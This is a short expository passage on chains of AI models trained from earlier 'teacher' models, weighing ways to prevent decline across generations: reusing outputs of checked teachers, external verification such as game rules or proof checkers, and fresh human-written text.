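A developer could keep the outputs of earlier checked teachers in the training data, which would tie later students to conduct that people examined closely. This would slow progress, because if each teacher contributed equally, only a tenth of the data would come from the newest and most capable teacher by the tenth generation.

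Verification can also prevent decline, because it adds information that the teacher's outputs don't contain. AlphaGo Zero could keep improving by training on its own games because the rules of Go determined who had won. Proof checkers and software tests can play the same role in parts of mathematics and programming, but they prevent decline only in the abilities they test. A chain could produce valid proofs for 50 generations while its models gradually became less likely to express uncertainty.

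New human-written text would restore variety in both behavior and ability. But a student trained on it no longer learns only from a checked teacher, and it may pick up abilities that no earlier model in the chain had.
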